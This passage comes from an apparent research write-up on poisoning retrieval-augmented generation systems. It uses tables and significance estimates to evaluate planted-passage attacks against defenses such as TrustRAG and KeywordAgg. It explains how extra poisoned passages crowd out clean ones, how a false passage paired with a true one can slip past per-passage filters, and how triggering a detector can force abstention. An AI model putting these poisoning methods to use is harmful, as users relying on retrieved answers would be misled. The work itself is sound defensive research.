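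| NQ, one passage | 64 | 32 | 46 |
| NQ, five passages | 92 | 91 | 14 |

Testing only with one poisoned passage would favor the detector on both collections, while testing only with five would make it look worthless. Combining the two defenses might cover both cases, but the tests don't include this.

The score gap detector fails with more than one model and more than one retrieval setting. With Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, it caught 78 of 80 target answers with one passage but none of 100 with five. In the main tests, the retriever encoded up to 512 tokens of a poisoned passage but only 128 of a clean one, which could have made the poisoned passages easier to detect. When all passages had the same limit, the detector still caught 65 of 66 target answers with one passage and none of 95 with five.

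The defense's success against one passage also has a drawback that the count of target answers does not measure. An AUROC of 0.999 means that the detector finds nearly every poisoned set of passages suspicious, including those for the 40 questions on which the attack had failed, so the system would probably abstain on most of those questions too. An attacker who only wanted to stop the system from answering could do so by planting a passage that triggers the detector.

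### When one poisoned passage is enough

A high success rate with five poisoned passages doesn't show whether the attack needed all five. Dahal and Xiong tested this by regenerating the answers, first with every poisoned passage removed and then with each poisoned passage kept on its own.

| Outputs per 100 | HotpotQA, one passage | HotpotQA, five | NQ, one | NQ, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the target under attack | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
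| Of these, did not contain it with clean passages | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| Of those, lose it again when the poison is removed | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |
| Contain the target under attack, and a single poisoned passage reproduces it | 57 | 96 | 60 | 91 |

The second row gives the success rate corrected for target answers that already appeared before the attack. On HotpotQA with one passage, 14 of the 60 outputs contained the target before the attack, so the attack can account for at most 46. On NQ, the correction is only 2. The third row is a further check that the poisoned text, rather than another difference between the two runs, caused the change.

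A single passage was enough to reproduce almost every case, including all 96 from the five-passage attack on HotpotQA. In that removal test, the passage stood alone because the attack had pushed every clean passage out of the top five. The real one-passage attack did less damage. Its passage had to compete with clean text, and the target appeared 60 times instead of 96. The extra passages seem to help mainly by displacing clean ones. When the system retrieved ten passages instead of five, some clean ones returned, and the target appeared 78 times under the five-passage attack, down from 96.

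The remaining evidence matters in the one-passage attack as well. HotpotQA lists the passages that support each reference answer. The target appeared in 10 of 21 outputs when all of these passages were still in the prompt, and in 19 of 22 when none were.

Using a larger model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, barely changed these results. With one poisoned passage, 57 outputs contained the target, and a single passage could reproduce 54 of them. With five, 95 outputs contained the target, and a single passage could reproduce all 95.

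### False passages that need a true one

Some attacks might work only in combination with honest text. In the earlier example of a question about where a film's director was born, an honest passage $A$ names the director, and a planted passage $B$ gives a false birthplace for that person without mentioning the film. Neither passage alone should produce the false answer. A filter that examines passages one at a time may find nothing wrong with $B$, and a removal test would show that $B$ is harmless on its own.

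Dahal and Xiong built 311 questions of this type from HotpotQA and called the test split knowledge. Let $T(S)$ be 1 if the target appears when the prompt contains the passages in $S$ along with the same background passages each time. An attack counts as a strict success only if

$$T(\{A,B\})=1\quad\text{and}\quad T(\{A\})=T(\{B\})=T(\varnothing)=0.$$

| Retriever and model | Target with clean passages | Target under attack | New under attack | One poisoned passage is enough | Strict successes |
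|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 8B | 10 | 27 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama 3 8B | 8 | 18 | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 0 |

By an ordinary count, the attack succeeded 27 times in the first row, but only 7 of those successes needed both passages. In 17 cases, a single planted passage produced the target by itself, although it was designed not to. A model asked about a birthplace may repeat whichever one is stated in the passage it receives.

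Strict successes are rare partly because of retrieval. With Contriever, $A$ and $B$ were both in the top five for only 149 of the 311 questions, and the strict rate among those is about 5%. The larger model had no strict successes, which is encouraging, but so few questions can't rule out a true rate of around 2%.

The two counts also give very different results for the defenses. TrustRAG stopped 6 of the 7 strict successes, but over all 311 questions it removed 10 of the 27 target answers and introduced 20 new ones, ending with 37. These counts come from string matching, so many of the 20 may be mentions in long answers, as the manual check showed for the main attack. KeywordAgg also stopped 6 of the 7 strict successes and ended with 25 target answers.

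### Small samples and adapted defenses

Each condition in the main tests has only 100 questions, and they aren't fully independent because they share poisoned passages in groups of ten. Even if they were independent, 20 preventions and 20 introductions would be compatible with a true net effect from about −12 to +12 points. Korn used 921 questions, and the 95% interval for a success rate of 45.9% ran from 42.7% to 49.2%. With 100 questions, the interval around 46% runs from about 37% to 56%. The largest effects are clearly larger than this uncertainty. For example, TrustRAG's net reduction of 64 points with five passages on HotpotQA has an interval of 55 to 73 after allowing for the groups.

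Dahal and Xiong also stress that they tested adapted versions of the defenses, so their results for KeywordAgg don't apply to RobustRAG's certificate. Results for the adapted TrustRAG differ widely from those for the original. Zhou, Lee and colleagues, who developed TrustRAG, reported that it cut the attack success rate from 81% to 18% with Llama 3.1 8B and one PoisonedRAG passage on HotpotQA. Dahal and Xiong found no change with Llama 3 when they measured success by string matching.

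The scoring rule probably doesn't explain this. The undefended system in the TrustRAG test had an accuracy of 27% and an attack success rate of 81%. These add up to 108%, so some answers must have counted as both correct and hijacked, which is what string matching produces. The different model, the adapted code or the length of the answers is a more likely cause, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

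### Whether the defended system is still useful

TrustRAG's low endorsement counts would mean little if it achieved them by refusing to answer or by answering vaguely. To check, Dahal and Xiong ran each defense on 200 separate clean questions per collection and used the judge to assess whether the answers were correct, since exact match was useless for TrustRAG's long answers.

| HotpotQA, 200 clean questions | Judged correct | Judged wrong | Uncertain | Possible range of correct answers |
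|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 87 | 33 | 80 | 44–84% |
| KeywordAgg | 75 | 21 | 104 | 38–90% |
| Prompt control | 74 | 30 | 96 | 37–85% |
| TrustRAG | 29 | 24 | 147 | 15–88% |

The judge labeled 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers uncertain, and 139 on NQ. The last column shows the resulting ranges. If every uncertain answer were wrong, TrustRAG would have cut the number of correct answers by at least two-thirds. If every one were right, it would have raised accuracy above the highest level possible for the undefended system. These ranges assume that the judge's other labels are right, but people disagreed with about a quarter of them.

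Comparing answers question by question doesn't show whether TrustRAG makes the system much less helpful either. Of the 87 HotpotQA questions that the undefended system answered correctly, TrustRAG got 20 right and 5 wrong, and the judge was uncertain about the other 62. Zhou, Lee and colleagues reported slightly higher clean accuracy on HotpotQA with TrustRAG (74%) than without it (71%). If they also searched for the reference answer as a string, long answers would have had an advantage there too. Human readers could grade the 286 uncertain TrustRAG answers in a few days. Until someone does, we can't tell whether the judge endorsed so few of TrustRAG's answers because the system had become much less helpful.
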